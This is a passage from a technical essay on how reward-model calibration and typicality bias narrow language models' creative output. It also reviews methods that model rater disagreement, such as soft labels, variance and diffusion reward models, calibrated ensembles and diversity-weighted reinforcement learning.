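$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Dividing the last term by $\beta$ and taking the exponential gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The ideal solution multiplies this by the starting probability itself, so

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

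The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the power is 6. If the starting model splits 60 to 40 between two such answers, the trained model splits $0.6^6$ to $0.4^6$, or about 92 to 8.

The power applies to the probability of each exact text, so the most common idea doesn't always end up with the largest share. Suppose the river's 60% is spread evenly over six wordings, while the pickpocket's 40% is always the same sentence. A power of 6 then raises the pickpocket's share to 99.9%.

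The published estimates of $\alpha$ can't go straight into this formula, because they apply to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the equivalent weight is $\alpha/T$. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the power is about 1.4 for a 15-token metaphor and 1.06 for a 100-token answer. The 60 to 40 split then becomes 64 to 36 for the metaphor and 61 to 39 for the longer answer, both far from 92 to 8.

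The bias could still matter. An answer one standard deviation more typical than another scores about 0.35 higher, which multiplies its odds against the other by 33 if $\beta$ is 0.1. Suppose a model starts out writing stories in stock phrases as often as stories in many unusual wordings. If the stock stories are one standard deviation more typical, the ideal trained model would write them 97% of the time. The estimates therefore suggest that the push towards familiar writing could be strong, but they don't support the power of 6.

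If people prefer familiar metaphors, a reward model that scores them higher agrees with human judgement, so typicality bias isn't necessarily a calibration error either. But raters see only two answers at a time, so preference pairs don't record that someone who likes a river metaphor in one comparison might be tired of it after reading it fifty times. *Verbalized Sampling* makes the related point that biased preference data could cause mode collapse even with a perfect reward model.

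### How similar models' answers really are

The best-known evidence of narrow output comes from *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

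Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined these results in September 2026. One version of the *Artificial Hivemind* paper describes two primary clusters of answers to the time prompt, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found more than two clusters, both in their own data and in 2,150 answers that the original team shared with them. In the shared answers, 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving. Output with one metaphor at 90% is even narrower than output split equally between two. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so the results for time overstate how narrow metaphors are in general.

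Their more important criticism concerns the reference that Jiang and colleagues gave for the similarity scale, which was random pairs of answers to different prompts. These pairs have a median similarity of about 0.11, but they share no topic, so almost any two sensible answers to one prompt would be more alike. (Another version of the *Artificial Hivemind* paper says that these pairs are not a matched baseline.) Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that used different ideas, such as a river and a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the ideas.

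| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by a language model's labels | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by clustering | 32% |
| Same prompt, any ideas, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 61.2% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that two answers express the same idea. But same-prompt pairs overall exceed that threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the similarity still needs explaining. The 61.2% comes from min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety, though Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that it does.

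Neither team compared the models with people answering the same prompts. Human writers might also often compare time to a river, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. For essays, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites work by Moon and colleagues (2025), who found that each extra essay adds less variety to a growing collection when models write the essays than when people do.

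Models also appear able to write more varied answers than they usually do. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after its method, which asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. The table shows the diversity of the answers when the researchers asked for one at a time, five at once, and five with probabilities. Higher scores mean more diverse answers.

| | One answer | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
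|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for five answers alone produced 59% to 89% of the total gain, so adding the probabilities contributed the smaller share. The full method lowered quality scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1 to 3 points out of 100. These results show that prompts can restore some variety, but they don't show that typicality bias caused the loss.

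Rewording a single request may vary the style of the answers more than their ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers' embeddings more varied. Under the most effective ones, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. But the estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the share of answers the language model couldn't classify roughly doubled.

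### Base model or preference training

If a model's output is already narrow before preference training, reward scores didn't cause that narrowness. *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, published in August 2026, looked for such early narrowing in four open models from the Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 families. Developers train these models in three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that can be checked as correct. After SFT alone, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most of the 100 prompts, and the later stages raised it only modestly. The same prompts also tended to produce the most uniform answers at each stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 from one stage to the next.

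A cheerful opening phrase also narrowed the output of three base models, with no fine-tuning or reward scores. The models completed "Here is a metaphor about time" with varied metaphors, including a rubber band and a worm. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence made the answers much more uniform. Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, Olmo 3 7B to a thief in 85% and Qwen3 8B to a thief in 76%.

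In another experiment, they fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics. When the metaphor used a comparison the model already favoured, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92% of its answers. When the metaphor compared time to a sandwich, the model kept comparing time to a river until the training data included five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning amplifies existing preferences rather than introducing new ones, although the sandwich result shows that it can introduce new ones with enough examples.

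These experiments make it unlikely that reward scores are the only cause, but they don't rule out a contribution. The experiments cover only five metaphor topics, and the prompt that made base models sound like assistants may have worked because the pretraining data contained chatbot text. The example answers used for SFT can also come from models that have already had preference training, so older reward scores could have shaped the narrow output after SFT. For Olmo 3, the example answers came from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.

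In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found a larger role for preference training in one case. They compared two versions of Olmo 3 7B, Think and Instruct, which went through the same three training stages with different data. Think learned from the step-by-step reasoning of two teacher models. Instruct started from the model produced by Think's first stage and then learned from a broader mix of answers. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much of the base model's variety each stage removed.

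| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 points | −38 points |
| DPO | −4 points | −23 points |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 points | −5 points |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

DPO accounts for about a third of the total variety Instruct lost and almost none of what Think lost, probably because Think had little left to lose. DPO's effect on Instruct was largest on summaries and reasoning about code. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* used only open-ended prompts, which may be why it found only a modest effect.

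Even the 23 points don't measure the effect of reward model errors, because DPO uses no separate reward model and a language model judged some of the pairs. Some loss of variety is also desirable, because trained models write fewer bad answers. Counting only correct answers left 38% of the loss on a programming task and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. The loss can't be split this way for stories, because no program can check whether a story is correct. After training, both versions wrote about 2.6 distinct kinds of story per prompt, down from the base model's 6.9, but an LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

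The reinforcement learning stage shows why the formula shouldn't be taken too literally. It had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which corresponds to $\beta = 0$. In theory, an ideally trained model would then write only the highest-scoring answers. But variety changed by just 4 or 5 points on average, and in Think it rose, so training evidently stopped far from that end point. The rewards were for verifiable tasks, where many answers can be equally correct, so this result is only weak evidence about training on a scalar score for stories.

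### What a causal test would need

The Olmo 3 comparison varied the training data and stages, and the metaphor experiments varied the examples and prompts, but neither varied the calibration of a reward model. To show that calibration errors narrow the output, researchers would have to train copies of the same language model with reward models that differ only in calibration.

Researchers could take one reward model, collect ratings from many people for several good answers to each prompt, and use the ratings to correct the scores so that equally rated answers score equally. They would then train three copies of the same language model, one on the original scores, one on the corrected scores and one on scores with the errors doubled, using the same prompts, $\beta$ and number of steps. If score errors contribute to narrowing, the output should become less varied as the errors grow. A fourth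 copy, trained on scores with the estimated typicality term removed, would test separately whether typicality contributes.

Keeping everything else equal is hard. The reward models should all be equally good at rejecting bad answers. Otherwise, one copy might show more variety only because it writes more nonsense. Their scores should also have the same spread, because a wider spread has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$. Removing errors reduces the spread slightly, so the researchers would need to rescale the corrected scores or compare copies that have moved equally far from the starting model.

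Human raters should judge the quality of the trained models' answers and count the distinct ideas in them, since embedding similarity is often high even for different ideas. Human writers should answer the same prompts to provide a baseline. If the copy trained on corrected scores were as narrow as the others, the base model or SFT would be the more likely cause. Running the test from both the base model and the fine-tuned one would help to separate these causes.

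Researchers could first test this without training a model. They could save 64 answers per prompt, use the original and corrected reward models separately to pick the best answer from each of many random batches of 16, and count the different ideas among each model's picks. This would measure how much calibration errors narrow the range of ideas in best-of-n sampling, though the effect in reinforcement learning could be larger or smaller.

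## Reward models that represent disagreement

Even a perfectly corrected score is a single number, so it can't show whether readers agree about an answer. Several groups have therefore built reward models that predict disagreement. Some predict the share of raters who prefer an answer, and some give a variance alongside the score. Others predict a whole distribution of ratings, or combine votes from several reward functions that together represent a panel of readers.

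### Predicting the share of raters

The smallest change is to the labels. If 60 out of 100 people prefer the pickpocket metaphor to the river, a developer can store the share, 0.6, instead of a single winner. Researchers call the share a soft label and the single winner a hard label. Write $\bar p$ for the share who prefer answer A and $\Delta$ for A's score minus B's. The Bradley-Terry loss becomes

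$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\bar p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\bar p)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

Training on the 100 votes separately gives the same best-fitting gap, 0.41, so soft labels are mainly a compact way to keep every vote. The network still returns one score per answer, and developers can use it like any other reward model.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of label in reward models built on Llama 3.2 3B and tested on the human votes in PPE. Soft labels lowered the Brier score from 0.295 to 0.236 with MultiPref as training data, and from 0.285 to 0.267 with HelpSteer3, another dataset with several raters per pair. Even with soft labels, the HelpSteer3 model's probabilities scored worse than always predicting 50%, which gets 0.25.

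Soft labels did worse than hard labels on RewardBench, the reverse of the MultiPref result, with a Brier score of 0.209 against 0.194 (lower is better). RewardBench counts one answer in each pair as correct, which favours a confident model even when people are less sure. Soft labels bring a model's probabilities closer to the share of raters who prefer each answer, but a developer who checks only RewardBench could conclude that they make the model worse. Neither test gives separate results for creative writing.

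Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so Padmakumar and colleagues tried to supply the missing votes artificially. They had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its sampling. If $v$ of the ten votes go to one answer, the pair gets a margin $m$, which enters the loss as follows:

$$m = \frac{|v-5|}{5} \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

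The margin is 0 for a five-five split and 1 for a unanimous vote. It pushes the scores of undisputed pairs further apart but doesn't pull those of disputed pairs together, because a pair with a margin of 0 gets the ordinary loss. This can make the model overconfident. Suppose raters choose the same kind of answer in 90% of similar pairs and the synthetic votes are always unanimous. The margin then raises the best-fitting score gap from 2.20 to about 3.10, and the predicted share from 90% to 96%.

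The formula also doesn't account for which answer the synthetic votes favour. If the human rater chose the pickpocket and all ten synthetic votes went to the river, the margin is still 1, and the loss pushes the pickpocket's score up as if everyone had preferred it. The ten votes also come from one language model, so their spread may be a poor measure of how readers divide.

Padmakumar and colleagues are unusual in reporting separate results for prompts with several correct answers. On those 106 pairs, the correlation with the estimated share of raters rose from 0.572 to 0.626, and the average error fell from 26 to 23 percentage points. The rise in correlation is small compared with the uncertainty for a sample of that size, but since both models scored the same pairs, a paired test could show more clearly whether the difference is real. On the 44 pairs with a single correct answer, the correlation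 hardly changed (0.802 and 0.799). The largest gain was on PRISM, from 0.472 to 0.658, but that result comes from 25 pairs, and the correlation fell on two of the four datasets used for training.

### Adding a variance

A predicted share of 50% doesn't distinguish indifference from an even split between strong preferences. The distributional reward model that Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Diverging Preferences* tries to separate these cases by predicting a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. The difference $d$ between a rater's opinions of two answers then follows a normal distribution:

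$$d \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\, s_A s_B\big)$$

Someone who likes one of two similar answers probably likes the other, and the correlation $\rho$ accounts for this. During training, Zhang and colleagues based $\rho$ on the share of raters who called the pair a tie.

Fixed cut-offs turn the difference $d$ into a rater's label. The label is a tie if $d$ is below 0.5 in absolute value, a slight preference between 0.5 and 1.5, and a significant preference above 1.5. Training brings the predicted probability of each label close to the share of raters who gave it.

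If the pickpocket's mean is 0.2 higher than the river's and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 83% of raters will call a tie. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it predicts that only 26% will call a tie, while 19% will significantly prefer the pickpocket and 13% the river. A Bradley-Terry score can't represent this contrast.

For HelpSteer2, whose raters graded each answer on a five-point scale, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model that predicts the probability of each grade. An answer counts as divisive if the model predicts that the lowest and highest grades are both likely. The table compares the models' accuracy on individual labels and their ability to detect pairs of answers on which raters strongly disagreed (measured by AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5).

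| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, from winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, from ties and strengths | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each grade | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The second row shows an older method that learns only which answer won. The comparison suggests that training on ties and strengths of preference helps, although the two mean-variance models also differ in whether they allow correlated opinions. An AUROC of 0.615 is still low.

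These models are meant to predict the full distribution of opinion, but the test only measures whether they can identify pairs of answers that raters disagree about. It doesn't show whether, when a model predicts that 19% of raters will significantly prefer an answer, 19% actually do. Both datasets include creative requests, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the models detected disagreement on them.

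### Why comparisons alone do not determine a variance

Fang and colleagues identify a basic difficulty with mean-variance models that learn only from winners. If opinions of the two answers are independent, the predicted share who prefer A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean gap of 0.5 with a combined standard deviation of 2 gives 60%. So does a gap of 5 with a standard deviation of 20. More generally, adding a constant to all the means or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no predicted share. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant and the multiplier could even vary from prompt to prompt. The data then can't show whether a poem divides readers more than a recipe does.

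Most datasets make this worse because they have only two answers per prompt. The model then has to estimate two means and two standard deviations from one observed share. Even with perfectly measured shares, a prompt needs at least four answers before there are as many shares as quantities to estimate. A network applies what it learns from one prompt to others, which helps in practice but doesn't guarantee correct estimates. The cut-offs in the model by Zhang and colleagues remove part of the ambiguity, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by ten would change the predicted number of ties.

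Fang and colleagues add judgements of single answers. Imagine asking people whether a metaphor is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. The researchers call these two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, anchors. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of people who place the answer above each threshold, then

$$z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k) \qquad s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2} \qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

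In this example, the thresholds are −1 for acceptable and 1 for excellent. If 84% of readers find the river at least acceptable and 16% find it excellent, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares for the pickpocket are 69% and 31%, its mean is also 0 but its standard deviation is 2. Two thresholds are needed because many combinations of mean and standard deviation would fit a single share.

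The training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$. The first term fits the soft labels for pairs, and the second fits the class of each single answer (below both thresholds, between them or above both). Fang and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the estimated means and standard deviations approach the true ones as the amount of both kinds of data grows.

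The proof assumes that the anchor labels reflect the same opinions as the preferences, but in the experiments on real data the labels came from a Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 judges. The researchers sorted the answers by machine score and placed the thresholds at fixed percentiles, so each answer got one class. That label doesn't show how many people would call the answer excellent. The learned variance may therefore partly measure how hard it is to predict another model's score from the text. A developer could avoid this by collecting the two judgements from several people per answer.

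The gains on human votes were uneven. For models trained on HelpSteer3, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved the Brier score on PPE from 0.264 to 0.246. That is slightly better than always predicting 50%, but the model's log score of 0.742 was worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. For MultiPref, the anchors improved the Brier score from 0.242 to 0.239, but the plain Bradley-Terry model with soft labels did better, at 0.236.

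On RewardBench the anchors helped much more, raising the accuracy of the MultiPref model from 73.2% to 80.4%. This gain may have come from the extra labels passing on a strong judge's knowledge of quality, which could help even a model that doesn't predict a variance. None of the baselines received those labels, so the experiment can't separate their effect from any benefit of predicting a variance. The predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without anchors and less so with them, which is clearer evidence for the method. The measured improvement concerns the share of raters, and Fang and colleagues didn't test creative writing separately.

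### Predicting a whole distribution

A normal distribution has one peak, so a mean-variance model predicts that the most common opinion lies in the middle even when half of readers love a rhymed poem and half hate it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes the single-peak restriction by using diffusion, a technique from image generation.

A language model with fixed weights first turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, $h$. In training, the researchers take a real rating $r_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

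$$r_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the rating remains at step $t$. A small network learns to predict the noise from the noisy rating, the step and $h$, using a squared-error loss. To score a new answer, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which yields one possible rating. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of ratings, which can form two groups if similar answers received both high and low ratings in training.

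The main version learned from 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 qualities. A second version learned from 273,000 preference pairs, which contain no ratings, so the researchers gave the winner and loser in each pair artificial ratings one unit apart. Two peaks in the second version's predictions may simply mean that similar answers sometimes win and sometimes lose.

Wang and colleagues compared the main version's predictions with the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. They used three distances, where lower values mean a closer match. The earth mover's distance accounts for the order of the ratings, and the L1 distance is twice the total variation distance.

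| Prediction | Quality rated | Earth mover's | Jensen-Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | Helpfulness | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Same distribution for every answer | Helpfulness | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Diffusion model | Correctness | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Same distribution for every answer | Correctness | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

For helpfulness, the diffusion model was closer to the human ratings on all three measures than a baseline that predicts the overall distribution of ratings for every answer without reading it. For correctness, the model was closer only on the earth mover's distance, and the baseline was closer on the other two measures. Each answer had only a few human ratings, so even a perfect model would have distances above zero. Without an estimate of that minimum, it is hard to tell how much the model could still improve.

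The model predicted distributions with several peaks more often when raters disagreed more. For helpfulness, it did so for 37.6% of answers whose ratings differed by at most one grade, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness were almost the same (37.6%, 54.7% and 62.0%). The trend is evidence that the model has learned something about disagreement, but it is a weak signal for any single answer. Helpfulness ratings were two or more grades apart for about 53% of the answers with several predicted peaks, compared with about 43% of all answers.

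The human data also give less support to the idea of separate camps than Wang and colleagues suggest. Wang and colleagues report that 28% of answers have helpfulness ratings in separated clusters, but such gaps can also arise by chance. If 40% of people would give an answer the middle rating, 20% each of the neighbouring ratings and 10% each of the extremes, the distribution would have a single peak. Three random ratings from it would still skip at least one point on the scale between the lowest and highest 40% of the time. Many more ratings per answer would be needed to distinguish two camps from ordinary scatter.

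The diffusion model averaged 66.2 on six standard tests of reward models, compared with 62.3 for a scalar model and 64.1 for another distributional model, both trained on the same data. The Qwen3-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model averaged 76.9. Diffusion didn't make ordinary ranking worse, but it has no advantage over the best scalar models at that task. It is meant to capture the full distribution, and it had some measured success in doing so for helpfulness. The test used general chat, and no results are reported separately for stories, poems or slogans.

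### Combining several reward functions

The remaining approach keeps ordinary scores but uses several sets of them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, treat each reward function as a voter with a weight. If function $j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, the predicted share who prefer A is the total weight of the functions that score A higher:

$$\hat p(x,A,B)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,A)>r_j(x,B)\big]$$

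The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between $\hat p$ and the true share of raters $p^*$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Unlike a single score, an ensemble can reproduce circular majorities such as the one among the river, the pickpocket and the weaver.

Halpern and colleagues prove that about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ reward functions are enough to keep the average squared error to at most $\varepsilon$, even if the population contains more kinds of reader than that. Their proof starts with a panel of $k$ people chosen at random, whose preferences get equal weight. For any pair, the share of the panel that prefers the first item varies around the true share $p^*$ with variance $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The average squared error over random panels is therefore at most $1/(4k)$, so at least one panel has an error that small. Eight functions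 can keep the average squared error to at most 1/32, or about 18 percentage points after taking the square root. The guarantee requires 25 functions to reach 10 points, though a well-chosen ensemble may need fewer.

The theorem shows that a good small ensemble exists, but not how to find it. Finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known shares for every pair, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The researchers also prove that developers can remove extreme functions with a limited loss of calibration. This result is of little use when people are divided, because a function counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with raters more than twice as often as the best possible function does. On MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so even the best function disagrees with 37% of votes. A function that always sided with the minority would disagree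 with 63%, which is less than twice 37%, so no function would count as an outlier.

In practice, Halpern and colleagues add one function at a time. The first learns from soft labels. After each step, they compute the remaining error $e=p-\hat p$ for every pair and train the next function on

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(e-\sigma(r_j(x,A)-r_j(x,B))\big)^2\Big]$$

They then refit all the weights. This loss depends on which answer comes first, but if pairs appear equally often in both orders, the target for $\sigma$ is one half plus $e$. Suppose 60% of people prefer the pickpocket and the first function scores it higher. The ensemble predicts 100%, so $e$ is −0.4 and the next function has a target of 10% for the pickpocket. It learns to score the river higher, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the split exactly.

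The researchers trained ensembles of up to eight functions, starting from Llama 3 8B, on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, summaries of Reddit posts, and PersonalLLM, whose "raters" are other reward models. On all four datasets, two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible single function, and the gains levelled off at around six.

The baseline is weak, however, because it predicts that 100% of people will side with the majority. If the majority share is $p$, the baseline's squared error is $(1-p)^2$, which is $0.75-p$ more than the error from always predicting 50%, $(p-0.5)^2$. The average majority is 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2, so always predicting 50% would have a lower error than the baseline on both, by about 0.12 and 0.01. It would have a higher error on PersonalLLM (76%) and the Reddit summaries (84%). A single Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels also predicts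 graded shares, but Halpern and colleagues don't compare their ensembles with one. Their results therefore show that several all-or-nothing votes predict these shares better than one vote does, but not that an ensemble is better calibrated than an ordinary reward model trained on soft labels.

To test whether the functions had learned different preferences, the researchers had them rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. Rank correlations between the MultiPref functions ranged from −0.33 to 0.69. An ensemble that represents different tastes must have low correlations, but noise would lower them too.

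The published examples differ mostly in tone and emphasis. When the prompt asked which sport is the most difficult, one function gave its highest score to an answer that included chess, and two others gave theirs to the same answer, which began with ice skating. The researchers selected these prompts because they illustrated the differences well. The ranking test used 50 prompts, which came from PRISM for three of the datasets and from the Reddit data for the fourth. No human evaluators checked whether the rankings matched the tastes of real groups, and none of the tests covered creative writing.

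### What to do with a predicted split

A single score trained on soft labels already combines everyone's votes, so averaging is the default. Even correct scores narrow the output when $\beta$ is small, so a developer who wants the output to reflect the spread of readers' preferences has to control $\beta$ as well as the labels.

A cautious developer can instead avoid disputed answers by subtracting part of the predicted spread from the mean. Wang and colleagues subtract 0.4 standard deviations, scoring answers by $\mu-0.4s$. Suppose the river has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the pickpocket has 3.2 and 1.5. The river wins by 2.8 to 2.6, although a small majority (55% if opinions are independent) would prefer the pickpocket. This penalty may be sensible for medical advice, where a bad answer does more harm than an excellent one does good. For poetry, it favours inoffensive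 poems over those that some readers love and others dislike.

The measured benefits of caution come from other kinds of task. In best-of-n tests, the rule improved the diffusion model's results by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Fang and colleagues also found that ranking answers by a low percentile of the predicted distribution gave better best-of-n results than ranking by the mean. They judged quality with another reward model, UltraRM-13b, which gives one score per answer, so their results can't show whether the rule neglects a minority. A large predicted variance may also come from the model's uncertainty rather than from disagreement among readers. Penalising uncertainty makes sense even for a poem, which is a reason to estimate the two separately.

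Developers can also use predicted disagreement to decide which prompts need different treatment. Zhang and colleagues applied their five-grade model to WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge, and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, people could reasonably disagree about whether the model should comply or refuse, and 8 were underspecified. They recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would make the results more reliable, but it would be a poor policy for a creative writing test because it could remove the prompts on which taste matters.

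The most direct way to use an ensemble is to keep several answers. Halpern and colleagues suggest training one language model per reward function, then showing the user a range of answers, merging them into one, or picking a model at random according to the weights. The researchers recommend random selection for story writing because, over many requests, minority tastes appear in the output in proportion to their weights. But each user still gets only one answer, which may reflect a taste they don't share. Showing several answers is more practical for short texts, since people can read three slogans in a few seconds but few would want to read three complete novels.

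For long texts, asking the user first is often more efficient. The system could ask whether the user wants a rhymed poem, or pick the model in the ensemble that best matches a stated preference, much like steering by a profile. Current evaluations may discourage asking. One model asked for clarification in six underspecified WildBench cases, and that response lost in five of them. For highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, can be better than any attempt to mirror opinion.

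### Multiplying quality by diversity

A different way to keep several answers is to reward variety directly, without predicting how readers divide. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, describe one such method, Diversified GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those with an above-average reward. In the diversified version, the reward for answer $i$ is

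$$R_i=Q_i\,D_i \qquad Q_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_i)-T}{\tau}\right)$$

$D_i$ is the average distance between the answer's embedding and those of the other answers in the group. $Q_i$ converts the reward model's score to a number between 0 and 1, using a threshold $T$ and a temperature $\tau$ that sets how sharply $Q_i$ rises around $T$. Multiplying the two means that an answer should get a high reward only if it is both good and different from the others.

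A simplified calculation shows how this could counteract a small scoring error. Suppose $T$ is 0, $\tau$ is 1, and two equally good metaphors score 0.5 (the river) and 0 (the pickpocket), which gives them quality terms of 0.62 and 0.50. Suppose also that two answers are 0.1 apart if they use the same metaphor and 0.3 apart if they use different ones. As river answers become more common, their diversity falls and the diversity of pickpocket answers rises. In a large group, the two rewards are equal when 61% of answers use the river. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and no diversity term, the same scoring error led to 99.3% of answers using it.

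The protection fails if the error is large. If the pickpocket scores −1.5, its quality term is only 0.18. Even when nearly every other answer uses the river, the pickpocket's extra diversity can't make up the difference, and it disappears. A reward model that marks down unusual writing can therefore still suppress it. If the reward model instead gives a high score to solemn nonsense, the diversity term encourages many different kinds of it.

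The overall level of the scores on a prompt cancels out in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here it also matters, because it can put every answer above or below the threshold $T$. If all the scores are far above $T$, $Q$ is close to 1 for every answer and only diversity counts.

DARLING, the other method that Albalak and colleagues describe, uses the raw reward model score as $Q$ and a trained classifier to group answers with the same meaning. $D$ is the share of the other answers that are in different groups. If the raw score is −1, a unique answer gets a reward of −1, while an answer with the same meaning as all the others gets 0. An implementation therefore has to keep the scores positive to avoid penalizing variety.

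Albalak and colleagues argue that reinforcing particular creative answers makes them common, and so less original. Their method keeps the model that writes the answers fixed and trains a separate model to write a short text, called a primer, that suggests how to approach the prompt. The primer's reward again multiplies quality by diversity, and adds a term for distance from a set of reference answers, so it also depends on the reward model.

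The researchers tested the methods on NoveltyBench with 64 answers per prompt and counted those that were novel, of high quality and distinct in meaning. Primers produced an average of 22.8 such answers, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for the two methods that train the answering model directly. The researchers trained the primer model only with Qwen3-8B, but its primers also increased the number of distinct answers from four commercial models by a factor of 4.5 to 10, while quality rose by 0.5% to 4.6%.

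Unlike most tests of disagreement models, this one concerns open-ended requests, but none of the four senses of calibration describes what it measures. If two unusual metaphors are equally distant from the other answers and pass the quality threshold equally well, a diversity reward gives them the same credit, even if 40% of readers would prefer one and only 2% would prefer the other. Combining the diversity term with the predicted share of readers who would prefer each metaphor could distinguish them, but the reward model would first have to predict that share accurately for creative writing.
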